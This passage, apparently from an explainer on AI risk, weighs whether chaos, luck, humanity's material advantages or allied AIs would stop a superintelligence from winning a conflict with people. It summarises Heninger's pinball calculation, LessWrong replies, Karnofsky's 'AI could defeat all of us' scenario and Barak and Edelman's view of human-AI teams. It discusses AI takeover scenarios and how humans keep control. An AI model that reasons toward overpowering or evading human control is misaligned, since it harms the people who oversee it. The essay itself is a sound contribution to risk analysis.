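*You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball* (Heninger, 2023) analyzes in detail a ball that bounces without friction between three round disks. The disks have radius $R$ and stand at the corners of a triangle, with gaps of length $L$ between them. The aim is to keep the ball among them as long as possible.

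Imagine two possible paths of the ball, side by side and a tiny distance $\varepsilon$ apart. They hit the disk at slightly different points, where its surface faces directions that differ by an angle of at least $\varepsilon/R$. Reflection doubles the difference, so the paths leave at an angle of at least $2\varepsilon/R$ to each other. By the time they have crossed the gap to the next disk, they are at least $2L\varepsilon/R$ apart. With $R$ = 2 cm and $L$ = 5 cm, every bounce multiplies the uncertainty by at least 5, and after $N$ bounces

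$$\varepsilon_N \;\ge\; \left(\frac{2L}{R}\right)^N \varepsilon_0 = 5^N\,\varepsilon_0$$

If we know the ball's starting position to within a hundredth of a millimetre, the uncertainty reaches 3 cm after five bounces. This is more than the radius of a disk, so we can no longer tell whether the ball will hit the next one. If we know the position to within the width of an atom, about $10^{-10}$ metres, the uncertainty reaches 2.4 cm after 12 bounces. Measuring the position 100,000 times more precisely lets us predict seven more bounces. Quantum mechanics prevents further progress, because measuring the position more exactly would make the ball's velocity less certain.

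The calculation is sound, but Heninger then claims that someone who can't predict what will happen can't plan a strategy that works consistently. He partly answers this himself by noting that professional players catch the ball on a flipper and aim it at ramps that return it safely, so they mostly avoid the chaotic part of the table.

In the LessWrong discussion *You can’t predict a game of pinball*, one commenter called the argument a non sequitur for this reason, and a reviewer quoted the writer Gwern's claim that professional players can go for days without losing a ball. The commenter also pointed out that control can require much less than prediction does. For example, hot plasma in a fusion reactor is extremely chaotic, but fast and fairly simple control systems hold it in place.

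The same figures show why feedback helps. Suppose a player could nudge the ball back to within 1 mm of the intended path after every bounce. In a nearly head-on collision, the next bounce would increase the error to about 5 mm, and the player would then correct it again. The ball could keep bouncing between the disks indefinitely. As with the thermostat, this wouldn't require predicting the ball's position far in advance. But an opponent in a conflict, unlike a pinball or plasma, can deliberately counteract the corrections.

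Heninger and Johnson acknowledge that their argument is limited because the statistics of a chaotic system are sometimes predictable even when its exact path isn't, and a superintelligence might be better than people at finding such patterns. They also suggest that chaos in the brain could make people harder to manipulate, because nobody could predict exactly how they would react. It is still unknown how much chaos in single neurons affects a person's behaviour.

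*Chaos alone is no bar to superintelligence* objects that if chaos prevented planning, it would prevent human planning too. To show that a superintelligence couldn't do much better than people, one would have to show that people have already found nearly all the regularities worth finding, which would also imply that human progress is almost over. A commenter on the pinball essay similarly argued that an AI doesn't have to overcome the limits of physics to beat humans, since chaos limits humans too.

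Luck could make the result of a conflict less certain. A commenter on *When do brains beat brawn in chess?* argued that when luck plays a large part, greater intelligence gives an advantage only on average, over a long time. Someone much cleverer than a meteorologist would hardly do better at predicting the weather on one day next year. A struggle for control of the world might happen only once, so the more intelligent side's advantage might not show.

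Whether this protects humanity depends on how many separate contests the struggle contains. If the stronger side has a 55% chance of winning each contest, and contests are independent, it has about an 84% chance of winning most of 101 contests and over a 99% chance of winning most of 1,001. Gwern's *Complexity no Bar to AI* similarly argues that small advantages in intelligence can have disproportionately large effects. But the contests aren't independent if a single piece of bad luck can decide many of them at once.

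### Material advantages and other opponents

Humanity would begin with nearly all the resources. People own the factories, power stations and armies, and they maintain the hardware that AIs run on. Leela's losses in odds games, where it starts with fewer pieces, show how much such an advantage can matter. A commenter on Heninger's essay argued similarly that in Go, even an infinitely intelligent player would lose to an average one who started with enough extra stones.

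Another commenter replied that people are giving AIs as many stones as they can. The handicap in an odds game stays fixed, but companies and governments keep connecting AIs to more of the economy because doing so is useful. The position at the start of a conflict would therefore depend on decisions that people haven't yet made. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* is optimistic about those decisions. It describes AI as a tool that people can and should keep under control, without drastic policies or technical breakthroughs, and rejects the idea that AI is a separate species.

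Holden Karnofsky, an analyst of AI risk, thinks AIs could defeat humanity even if they were no cleverer than people. *Some thoughts on “AI could defeat all of us combined”* quotes his comparison with a huge, fast-growing population of skilled humans on another planet who want to bring down civilisation and can reach us only over the internet. He thinks we should worry about them, and therefore about a similar number of AIs. His argument relies on numbers and skill, so it doesn't require judging a mind far beyond our own. It still depends on the AIs sharing a goal and acting together.

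Barak and Edelman argue that humanity would have help from AIs in a conflict with a superintelligence. They imagine two competing firms, one with a human chief executive and AI engineers and advisers, and the other made up entirely of AIs. The second firm benefits from AI leadership only if AIs are much better at long-term strategy, which Barak and Edelman doubt. They also think developers may be able to extract useful short-term parts from a system with long-term goals. And since it is often easier to check a solution than to find one, people might be able to check work they couldn't have done themselves.

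Chess is a discouraging precedent for teams of humans and AIs. In the 1990s and 2000s, a person working with a chess engine could consistently beat an engine alone. Barak and Edelman note that no major tournament for these teams seems to have taken place since AlphaZero, presumably because the human no longer contributes anything. They would answer that chess is the kind of short-term problem AIs excel at.

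Humanity might also have the help of an AI as capable as the one it was fighting. The result would then be as hard to predict as a game between two equally rated chess engines. But people would have to know that their ally shared their goals, and if they could ensure that for one superintelligence, they might have been able to ensure it for the other.
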